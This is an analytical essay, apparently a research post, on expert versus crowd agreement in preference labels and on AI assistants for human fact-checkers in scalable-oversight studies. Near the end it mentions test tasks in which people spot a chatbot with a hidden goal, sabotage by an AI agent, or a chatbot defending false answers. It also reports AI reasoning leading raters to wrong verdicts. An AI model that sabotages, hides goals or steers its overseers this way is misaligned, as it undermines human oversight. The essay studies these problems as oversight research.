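Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two groups' labels. With only two raters per group, there is no majority when they disagree, and the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. An analyst can fill the gap with a rule, but the result then depends heavily on the rule:

| Treatment of pairs of raters who disagree | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners |
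|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Count it as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

Jha's main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 items (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups gave different labels on about 680 of these items. They named opposite winners on about 265 of those, and on the rest one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. The items in this analysis are probably easier than average, so the groups may differ more on the excluded items.

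### How much of the gap is noise

These figures still need a noise floor, and Jha does not estimate how often two pairs of raters from the same group would differ.

A made-up example suggests that it could be nearly as often. Suppose all four raters come from one population. On half the items, 78% of people prefer the better answer, 17% call a tie and 5% prefer the other. The remaining items are close calls, where 40% prefer each answer and 20% call a tie. If raters choose independently, the results look much like MultiPref's:

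| | MultiPref | One population |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters from the same group disagree | 50.1% (experts) | 50% |
| Both pairs are unanimous | 27.6% | 27% |
| Unanimous pairs give different labels | 23.6% | 21% |
| Unanimous pairs name opposite winners | 9.2% | 10% |

The example shows that a reversal rate of 9.2% can arise without any difference between experts and crowd workers. I chose its percentages to produce that rate, so they are not an estimate of MultiPref's noise floor.

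Jha found a gap about as large in a second dataset, MT-Bench, although neither group of labellers was an ordinary crowd. MT-Bench is a set of test questions for chatbots, and the people who built it and a group of recruited experts had labelled the same answers. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

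MultiPref's existing labels could settle much of this. On some items, two of the four raters chose A and two chose B. If expertise made no difference, the experts would be on one side and the crowd workers on the other in a third of these cases. A share well above a third would show that the groups judge the answers differently. Jha does not report this share.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

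The experts' labels and the crowd's labels produced the same ranking of the six models. When the two groups disagree on individual comparisons, reversals in opposite directions cancel out in a model's win rate. For example, if a model wins 500 of 1,000 comparisons according to the experts, and the crowd reverses 50 results in its favour and 42 against it, its win rate rises by only 0.8 points.

In MultiPref, the disagreements between experts and crowd workers did not fully cancel out. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so random disagreement alone would produce shifts of about one point. The two groups therefore probably have somewhat different preferences among models, even if much of their disagreement on single items is noise.

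Whether such shifts change a ranking depends on how close together the models are. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it follows a bell curve, the chance that two neighbouring models with a gap of $g$ points swap places is

$$q = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{2.6}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Ten models spread evenly over the range that the six covered would be 2.2 points apart, so each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. There are nine such pairs, and the chance of at least one swap is roughly

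$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^9 \approx 0.87$$

which is close to Jha's figure of 0.86. With twenty models, a swap is almost certain. Public rankings often have many more models than that, and they tend to be bunched together.

The estimate is rougher than Jha's check suggests. The formula gives a 28% chance of a swap among six models, the same as resampling the real data. But the formula's 28% assumes evenly spaced models, and the real ones were not. Two were only 0.8 points apart, and that pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. With the actual gaps, the formula gives about 60%, so the match is a coincidence. It is still true that the ranking held partly by luck and that a longer one would be more fragile. A swap may be a minor change, though, if the two models were nearly equal anyway.

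### LLM judges and the crowd

Developers often check an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, so it matters which people they ask. Jha had three open models judge a sample of MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. All three agreed with the crowd's majority label more often than with the experts':

| | Matches experts | Matches crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
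| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

These figures cover only the pairs on which the judge's choice did not depend on the order of the answers. Across all pairs, the gaps shrink to between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval reaches zero. The effect is also small compared with the effects of answer order and reply format. Reversing the order of the answers reversed the first judge's choice on 44.6% of items. When only the required reply format changed, one judge gave the same label on 47.2% of items.

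Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowd tastes from crowd workers' preference labels, but could not test this without knowing what data the developers used. Another possibility is that the crowd and the judges called ties at similar rates, while experts called them at a different rate.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), an LLM judge also agreed more with lay users than with specialists on comparisons about diet and mental health. It agreed with lay users 80% of the time. Telling the model to act as an expert increased its agreement with specialists and lowered its agreement with lay users to 76%.

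The lean can disappear when raters have to apply written definitions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used a codebook, a document that defines each label, and compared several kinds of rater with the study's own human coders. Language models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with them less. Chatbot comparisons usually lack such definitions, so a judge has to use its own standard for a good answer.

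### Whether the experts are closer to the truth

MultiPref has no outside reference label, so it can't show that the experts' labels are correct and the crowd's are mistakes. Two experts who disagree half the time also can't both be right every time.

The experts would be worth following even if they were only modestly more accurate than the crowd workers. Suppose every item has a right answer, experts find it 80% of the time, crowd workers find it 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When two experts agree with each other and disagree with both crowd workers, the experts are right about 75% of the time. If both groups are right 80% of the time, either side is equally likely to be right. The labels look similar in both cases, so someone would have to check the roughly 265 reversed items, with enough time and evidence to establish which side was right.

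Many of those items may have no right answer. *Diverging Preferences* examined samples of MultiPref pairs on which raters clearly disagreed and recorded the reasons, allowing more than one per pair. Length or detail played a part in 38% of these pairs, formatting in 20%, an unclear request in 20% and errors in the answers in 14%. Subject expertise does not help a rater decide whether a list should have bullet points. The 14% may be too low, because the researchers who sorted the pairs could have missed errors that only a specialist would recognise.

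### Where trained judges do agree

Experts agree more in some other fields. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts and a larger group of crowd workers rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, such as how far the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions.

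The typical weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the cases where the experts' median verdict was that a reply was dismissive, at least one crowd worker considered it validating or understanding, a disagreement that never occurred between two experts.

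Experts considered one reply in the study, "Yea, we all wish things were different", dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. Different crowd workers marked it as validating, encouraging, understanding or dismissive. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give credit for good intentions, while experts judge the effect of the words. Training one set of crowd workers for an hour did not raise their agreement to the experts' level, and neither did averaging several ratings from another set.

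Here the LLM judge agreed more with the experts (median kappa 0.60) than with the crowd workers (median kappa 0.30, calculated from the published figures).

The experts may still have misjudged how the support felt. Recipients had rated it themselves on nine of the questions, and the crowd came closer to their ratings than the experts did on six of the nine, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that both the crowd and the recipients may have inflated their ratings out of politeness. Even so, experts are the natural choice for checking whether a reply follows the principles of good listening, but only the recipient knows whether it helped.

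Trained and general readers were similarly split on fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short passages by people and by AI, without saying which was which. When the AI worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers preferred its passage for quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57% (percentages converted from the published odds ratios). The trained readers also agreed with each other much more (kappa of 0.41) than the general readers did (0.08).

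Some of this may come from trained readers' ability to spot faults. They marked down text that a detection program could identify as AI-written, partly because it was full of clichés, but general readers did not. After the team trained the AI further on each author's complete works, most signs of AI writing disappeared and both groups preferred its passages (58% and 70%). The trained readers agreed with each other because they had learned a shared standard. That doesn't prove everyone should adopt it, since a reader who doesn't mind clichés isn't making a factual mistake.

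### Knowledge and taste

Two raters can disagree because they see different things in the answers or because they care about different things. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured these separately by asking which answer was better overall and which was clearer, more detailed, more correct and so on. Seven people judged 21 pairs of answers on which LLM judges had disagreed. They agreed on 92.8% of the questions about individual qualities but only 57.6% of the overall verdicts, so they mostly saw the same differences but weighed them differently.

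The sample is tiny and the researchers picked the pairs, but a much larger test with 21 language models as judges showed a similar pattern. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on individual qualities 85.9% of the time, excluding two models with a severe bias toward one position. Agreement was much lower on whether the final answer was correct (66.0%) and on factual accuracy (64.2%), the qualities on which knowledge should help most.

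In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) chose pairs of programs that were both meant to work, which removed much of the role of knowledge. One program might have more comments than the other, or be split into more functions. The 73 raters all had computer science degrees and had passed a test on recognising such differences. Three of them rated each of the 2,944 pairs on a six-point scale, from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other.

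Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 on comments. If they had picked among the six ratings at random, with each equally likely, the average difference would have been 1.94. The comparison is approximate because real raters do not use every rating equally often, but these experts' preferences had very little in common. More training in computer science is unlikely to change that, but information about the project might, since a program for beginners needs more comments than one for a specialist team.

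Some pairs in the study contained programs that differed in speed or memory use, which are not purely matters of taste. Some raters considered the worst case, while others considered the typical one. Either can be the right test, depending on how people will use the program. These disagreements come from missing context, as with the question about coffee and blood pressure.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts in language technology and IT scored AI-generated product proposals on factors such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The team then tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores. The model matched them exactly 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% on innovativeness. Giving it each expert's written criteria as well as their professional background, rather than the background alone, made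 it less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may be unable to put into words how they decide, or the reasons they gave afterward may differ from the ones they used.

The experts also rescored some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The paper does not give the number of proposals rescored, and the percentages would fit as few as eight scores. Still, one-point changes in both directions look more like noise or a shifting standard than steady progress toward a final verdict.

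### Answers that can be checked

The clearest test of expertise would be to have lay raters and specialists label the same model outputs, then check both groups' labels against answers that came from neither group. Recent studies each do only part of this.

In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts and professional fact-checkers examined the same 834 sections of chatbot answers, all of which a rater or an LLM judge had already flagged as possibly wrong. Before doing any research, the medical experts marked 65% as containing an error and the fact-checkers 47%. The fact-checkers also needed research more often to identify an error. This is what we would expect if medical experts can recognise from memory what others have to look up, but we can't tell from the labels alone how many of the extra errors they marked were real.

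Lay people can fail to notice that a medical answer is inaccurate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians sorted an older model's answers to medical questions into high and low accuracy. Members of the public then rated a selection without knowing where the answers came from. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers written by doctors. The study relied on the physicians' judgments to define accuracy, so it can't show how often the physicians were wrong.

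Specialists can often be wrong about claims in their own fields. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions they had proposed from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the tests contained an error that the researchers had inserted, such as a reversed cause and effect, and the rest were narrow claims that a cited source supported. The specialists knew that hidden tests would affect their pay, so lack of motivation is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

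Checking one claim in such a report can take hours, and the experts had 40 to check in each report. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI agents challenged existing labels with evidence and the experts judged each challenge. Those rounds gave the experts more time, more evidence and AI help, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of the three.

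## An AI assistant for raters who check facts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer than *DeepFact* did to separating the effects of evidence and AI advice. They built an AI fact-checker and showed different groups of raters different parts of its work, from search results alone to a full argument with a verdict.

Raters judged whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) said the team chose fact-checking because false statements by AI are a real safety problem, people already find them hard to check, and accuracy is arguably more objective than quality.

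The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim might be that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

The ordinary raters came from Prolific and had no special skill in checking facts. They could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, disputed or unsupported, but the analysis counted the last three as "inaccurate". A rater who found no source for a true sentence and called it unsupported was therefore marked wrong. An assistant could prevent some of these mistakes just by finding the source.

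### How the assistant reaches a verdict

The assistant works through five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims. A sentence about strawberries might contain two: that they are a source of vitamin C, and that the amount is a large part of what a person needs each day.
2. It searches the web, getting about five results per query, until it has enough to judge every claim.
3. It selects the most useful passages and quotes them word for word, with links.
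4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim. For the strawberries, it compares the 58.8 milligrams of vitamin C in 100 grams of fruit with an adult's daily need of 40.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

The team ran this process 50 times per sentence. On average, about 33 runs passed an automatic format check, and the most common verdict among those became the AI's verdict. Its confidence is the share of passing runs that reached that verdict. If 20 of 33 runs end in "accurate" and 13 in "inaccurate", the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 61%. Confidence can't fall below 50%, because there are only two possible verdicts. It was fairly well calibrated, meaning a verdict with 80% confidence was right roughly 80% of the time.

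The assistant used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team trained on fact-checks that people had written in the same five steps. Current models are much stronger, so the assistant's accuracy matters less here than how raters responded when it was right and when it was wrong.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In the first wave of experiments, 475 people judged sentences without the assistant. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for their individual ratings and 80.6% for their majority votes. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority votes without explaining the difference, but the AI is ahead either way.)

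The AI did worse than people where its confidence was low, which makes confidence-based routing possible. The developer sets a confidence threshold, accepts the AI's verdicts above it, and otherwise uses the majority vote of human raters. With a threshold of 62%, people judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, while the AI was right on 60.5%.

Write $s$ for the share of sentences that go to people, and $h$ and $a$ for the accuracy of people and the AI on those sentences. The gain over using the AI alone is

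$$s(h-a) = \frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct labels ($p = 0.012$).

Routing can't correct the AI where it is confident and wrong. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and raters would never see about 125 of them. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. Sending more sentences to people doesn't easily solve this, because they were less accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was confident.

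The team also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which it reported the gain, so the gain may be slightly too high. Other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

It is less clear that routing works elsewhere. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried it on material ranging from exam questions to lie detection. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain, tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, routing did 0.3 points worse on average than using only people or only AI, whichever was better. People and AI made different mistakes, so a perfect router could have gained more than ten points, but the AI's stated confidence was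 only a moderately good guide to which of its answers were right.

### Nine ways to show the same work

For the second wave, Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's output. All ten groups judged sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, and the main results cover the 280 sentences at or below 62%. These results are for individual ratings because the groups were too small for reliable majority votes.

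The table compares each group's accuracy with that of the unassisted group. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant. Every group that saw quoted evidence could also see the search results.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
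| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two opposed arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict was the only form of assistance that significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3% ($p = 0.023$). The unassisted accuracy is 69.3% in one of the paper's captions but 67.3% in the appendix, and the separate results for right and wrong AI verdicts also average to 67.3%.

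This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even if none of the nine displays had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. Quoted evidence also did significantly better than only two of the other displays, the verdict with confidence and the opposed arguments.

The team repeated part of the experiment with new raters, who could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Raters who saw quoted evidence scored 72.4%, and those without help scored 68.9%. The difference again favors quoted evidence, but it is smaller than in the original experiment and not statistically significant ($p = 0.348$).

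Extra time could explain some of the benefit of evidence, since all nine displays made raters slower, but it is not a good explanation by itself. Raters who saw only search results took the longest and scored 68.7%, barely better than working alone. The assistant may have helped by selecting a few relevant passages from a long list of results.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Raters can over-rely on an assistant by accepting wrong answers they would have caught alone, or under-rely on it by rejecting or ignoring correct ones. An average over all sentences can hide both problems, because a display that helps raters when the AI is right and harms them when it is wrong may leave the average almost unchanged.

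That happened when raters saw the AI's reasoning together with its verdict:

| | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters who read its full argument did worse than chance, while people working alone judged the same sentences correctly 61.5% of the time. When raters saw only the quoted evidence, accuracy rose by eight points where the AI was right ($p = 0.009$) and by 2.5 points where it was wrong. The smaller rise was not significant, but there was no sign that the evidence lowered accuracy.

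The harm from showing raters the AI's reasoning with its verdict is better established than the benefit of showing them evidence. The harm remained significant after correction for nine comparisons (p < 0.001 before correction), and it appeared again among raters who had a possible bonus as a reason to catch the AI's mistakes. When these raters worked alone, they did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but they still followed its wrong verdicts when they saw the reasoning.

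Warnings did not prevent over-reliance either. Raters read in several places that the assistant could mislead them, and on these sentences the assistant's confidence was at most 62%, which the display labeled as low. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with this confidence still did worse than unassisted raters, though this result is borderline ($p = 0.042$).

Whether a display helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the sentences, and the display adds $g$ points of accuracy there but costs $l$ points on the rest, the total change is

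$$a g - (1-a)l$$

For reasoning with a verdict, $g$ is about 15 and $l$ about 16, so the display breaks even when the AI is right about 53% of the time. If the gains and losses stayed the same as the AI improved, this display would do better than quoted evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. This helps explain why the best display depends on routing. Routing keeps the sentences on which the AI is most reliable away from people, leaving them with those where following its verdict does more harm.

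Jain and colleagues' way of measuring reliance is imperfect. They sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but an AI can quote good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. That may be why showing raters the evidence did no harm where the verdict was wrong. They also counted every mistake on a sentence that the AI got right as under-reliance, even if the rater never saw the verdict. The 21% error rate with quoted evidence partly reflects such mistakes, which shouldn't count as rejecting the AI's advice.

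*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found the same pattern with a much weaker AI, GPT-3.5. In the experiment, 80 people judged claims that other people had written to be hard to check. When GPT-3.5's explanation was right, people who read it judged 87% of the claims correctly, compared with 61% for people without help. When the explanation was wrong, they judged 35% correctly, compared with 49% without help. People who read Wikipedia passages instead scored 79% and 54% on the same two groups of claims. When people saw both the passages and a wrong explanation, their accuracy rose only from 35% to 43%, which was not a significant improvement. Giving people sources may therefore not be enough to protect them from a persuasive wrong answer.

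Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a more hopeful result in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim, could open the evidence with one click, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants who also got a written explanation were not significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts, but only 55–57% of them opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without an explanation. All participants saw the verdict, so the study can't show whether they would have done better without it. They could also easily avoid a mistake by choosing to do more research, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters were asked not to skip sentences.

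Raters also often rely too little on an AI assistant. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts online gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the quality of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. So a rater can trust an assistant too little on average and still fail to check its confident predictions.

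An assistant that cannot look anything up may do more harm. In one part of the study by Shi and colleagues, people answering factual questions saw up to three answers from a model without web access, each with a short rationale. Their majority votes were 26.3 points less accurate than those of people without help. However, the records do not show whether the team assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

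### Two opposed arguments

If one persuasive argument misleads raters, showing them the case for each side might help. Jain and colleagues gave one group two complete outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Each output included evidence, reasoning and a verdict. Unlike longer debates, this format didn't allow rebuttals.

This removed both the over-reliance and the benefit. Raters scored 64.9%, slightly below the unassisted group, though the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.37$). Compared with that group, they did no better where the AI's usual verdict was right and no worse where it was wrong.

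Raters may have ignored the arguments. The display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and raters who didn't want to read it all couldn't get a quick answer from two opposed verdicts. The assistant had also never been trained to argue for an assigned side, so better arguments might help more.

Si, Goyal and colleagues' experiment gives some support for that. Their participants also read a case for and against each claim, though each case was only a short paragraph. Accuracy was 73% on claims where the usual one-sided explanation was right and 56% where it was wrong, compared with 87% and 35% respectively when participants read the one-sided explanation. The two-sided version was still no better than the Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed the answer by failing to defend the false side, and 27% of participants' reasons mentioned that both paragraphs had reached the same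 answer. A stronger model would probably argue the false side more convincingly.

### Routing and evidence together

Jain and colleagues then combined the two methods that had worked. They collected enough additional ratings from people who saw quoted evidence to take majority votes, and used those votes for the 280 doubtful sentences. Accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted people rated the doubtful sentences and 87.7% for the AI alone.

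The extra two points may partly reflect practice as well as evidence. The unassisted votes came from the first wave, whereas the new experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, so the raters with evidence had probably had more practice. A better comparison would have collected votes with and without evidence at the same time and from the same pool of raters.

The third wave did that. Routing with unassisted majority votes reached 90.3%, and routing with evidence reached 90.5%. Both again beat the AI alone by more than two points, but evidence added only 0.2 points. Neither matched the 91.3%, possibly because these votes used fewer ratings per sentence than the earlier ones.

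### Why the help stopped helping

By the third wave, unassisted raters were much more accurate. Their individual accuracy was 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% on the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the second. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% ($p = 0.004$).

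Raters without evidence improved and nearly caught up with those who had it. The evidence does not seem to have become less useful, since raters who had it scored 73.3% in the second wave and the third-wave routing results imply about 75–76%. If practised raters had learned to find good sources themselves, an assistant that finds sources would help them less. An assistant that argues for a verdict could still mislead them, and because they now judged more items correctly on their own, it could turn more correct judgments into wrong ones.

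Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. This is plausible, since the raters came from the same pool and could have done this task or similar ones several times. But the published results compare groups, not the same individuals over time. Raters who found the work hard or dull may have stopped coming back, which would raise average accuracy even if nobody had learned anything.

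Raters may also have worked more slowly in the third wave. They completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first wave, while the four groups in the third averaged 13. But three of those groups had an assistant, which slows people down, so it isn't clear how much the unassisted group's pace changed.

Memory of particular sentences is a less likely explanation. If the software chose sentences at random, a rater who had done a typical amount of work in the first two waves would have already seen only one or two among 28 sentences in the third.

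Researchers could test this directly by inviting new and returning raters on the same day, giving both groups the same sentences, and randomly assigning evidence within each group. They could also separate people who had practised alone from those who had practised with the assistant, because the two kinds of practice may have different effects. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news more accurately while talking to a chatbot, but their accuracy on new items without it fell over four weeks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that studies need separate comparisons for what people can do with help, what they can do on new claims without it, and how both change over time. Jain and colleagues' third wave mixes the last two comparisons.

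### When the display decides the direction

According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), this kind of research at Google DeepMind aims for feedback as good as a person could give after understanding all of an AI's reasons for an output and reflecting on it without limit. But in these experiments, showing raters more of the AI's reasons often made their feedback worse.

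The clearest case is the group of roughly 110 doubtful sentences that the AI got wrong. Showing raters the evidence left their accuracy about the same or slightly higher, but adding the AI's reasoning and verdict led many of them to the wrong answer. Both displays used the same searches about the same sentences, so two developers who each believed they were giving raters better information could have collected labels that moved in opposite directions.

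The sentences could still have right answers, but more information doesn't steadily move raters toward the truth, because its effect also depends on the kind of information. Search results and quotations gave raters material to judge, while an argument with a verdict also gave them a conclusion they could adopt.

A reader commenting on a 2024 post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues raised a broader version of this problem for human values. The reader argued that people give different answers in different contexts, so their answers do not always directly reveal an underlying truth. Bridgers replied that people can misjudge their own values under poor conditions, and that expert judgment, discussion, time to reflect and AI assistance could all help. The reader doubted that these would be enough, and asked how people's judgments could have one "accuracy" when their conclusions depend on what they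 happen to read and how the arguments are framed. The reader preferred a notion of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

The fact-checking results show why the dispute is hard to settle without reference labels. Suppose the sentences the AI got right were all equally hard to check, and so were the ones it got wrong. Two unassisted raters would then agree on about 57% of the 280 sentences, two who saw quoted evidence on 62%, and two who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict on 66%. A researcher who had only these agreement figures would choose the display with the verdict, although it produced less accurate labels than quoted evidence alone.

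## AI help on nine datasets, from exam questions to lie detection

Xu and colleagues tested whether AI help also makes people more accurate on tasks other than fact-checking, using 1,886 items from nine existing datasets. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the team took its most common answer as its verdict. The table compares these verdicts with the majority votes of people who worked without the study's assistant, on the 60% of items that the team kept for testing.

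| Task | Items | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 300 | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Factual questions that can take several searches | 300 | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Hard questions about long stories | 300 | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Puzzles in logic, language and humour | 387 | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 146 | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Specialist academic questions | 147 | 12.5% | 19.3% |
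| Spotting a chatbot with a hidden goal | 100 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 106 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Spotting a chatbot that defends false answers | 100 | 73.3% | 81.7% |

The 420 people in the unassisted group were Prolific workers with experience evaluating AI, and they spent about three minutes on each item. They could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The team dropped the short factual questions from the later analysis because the AI got nearly all of them right.

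People mostly answered questions rather than comparing outputs, so the results bear most directly on preference labels that depend on whether an answer is correct, and bear little on labels that depend on taste. The three deception tasks are closer to ordinary labeling, since people read a transcript and decided whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. However, the reference labels for these tasks are flawed because a sabotage transcript counted as deceptive only if the sabotage succeeded, so a rater could lose a point for noticing a failed attempt.

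### Showing the two likeliest answers

In the first form of help, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, before giving their own answer. This resembles a preference comparison, except that people could reject both answers.

Xu and colleagues tested this help only on the 122 test items where the AI was least confident. Individual accuracy was 28.4% without help and 38.3% with it, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. The difference between people with help and the AI alone is less than one item. The 46 people who got this help were a separate group who saw only these items, and the paper does not describe random assignment between the groups.

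The accuracy of majority votes improved much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%. Voting added almost seven points to accuracy when people had no help, but almost nothing when they did, probably because raters who had all read the same two answers tended to make the same mistakes. A developer who already collects three labels per item would gain little from this assistant.

The individual gain came mainly from items that the AI got right:

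| | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy with two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain in points | 17.4 (p = 0.006) | 5.3 (p = 0.213) |
| People who adopted a suggestion | 77% | 61% |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. The evidence is weaker than in the fact-checking study, where raters who saw the AI's argument and verdict became less accurate on its mistakes. Here accuracy on the AI's mistakes did not fall. The 61% also includes people who took the second suggestion when it was right, and 22% of those who adopted a suggestion on these items gave the correct answer. The two gains differ by about 12 points, with a rough 95% interval from −2 to 26, so the difference could be due to chance.

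The AI's help could do less harm here, because people working alone had caught few of these mistakes. In the larger follow-up by Shi and colleagues, people without help were right on 36.7% of the items that the AI got wrong, while people shown up to three suggested answers were right on 20.6%. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is what we would expect if suggestions replace correct judgments as well as wrong ones.

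Xu and colleagues read individual items and got an idea of when suggestions help. On a question about a long story, people knew what to look for once they had a suggested answer, so they could find the passage and check the answer. On tedious puzzles, checking a suggestion took as much work as solving the problem, and people seemed to use the suggestion as a shortcut. On some puzzles and science questions, people missed the right answer even though it was the second suggestion, perhaps because they had settled on the first.

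### Splitting a question into parts

The second form of help was meant to focus human effort on the parts of a question where the AI was unsure. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People had to answer any smaller question where its confidence was below 80%, and could correct its other answers. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

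Splitting did not help overall. Individual accuracy was 26.3%, compared with 28.4% for people working alone. These are the numbers of correct majority votes on the 122 items:

| Task | Items | People alone | Two answers | Splitting | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that can take several searches | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Specialist academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
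| Puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Spotting deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

The most plausible success is on questions that take several searches. Such a question might ask for a politician who took up a post in the year of two other events, and people can look up each fact separately. The model passed almost half the parts of these questions to people. But the gain was two items out of 20, which could easily be chance.

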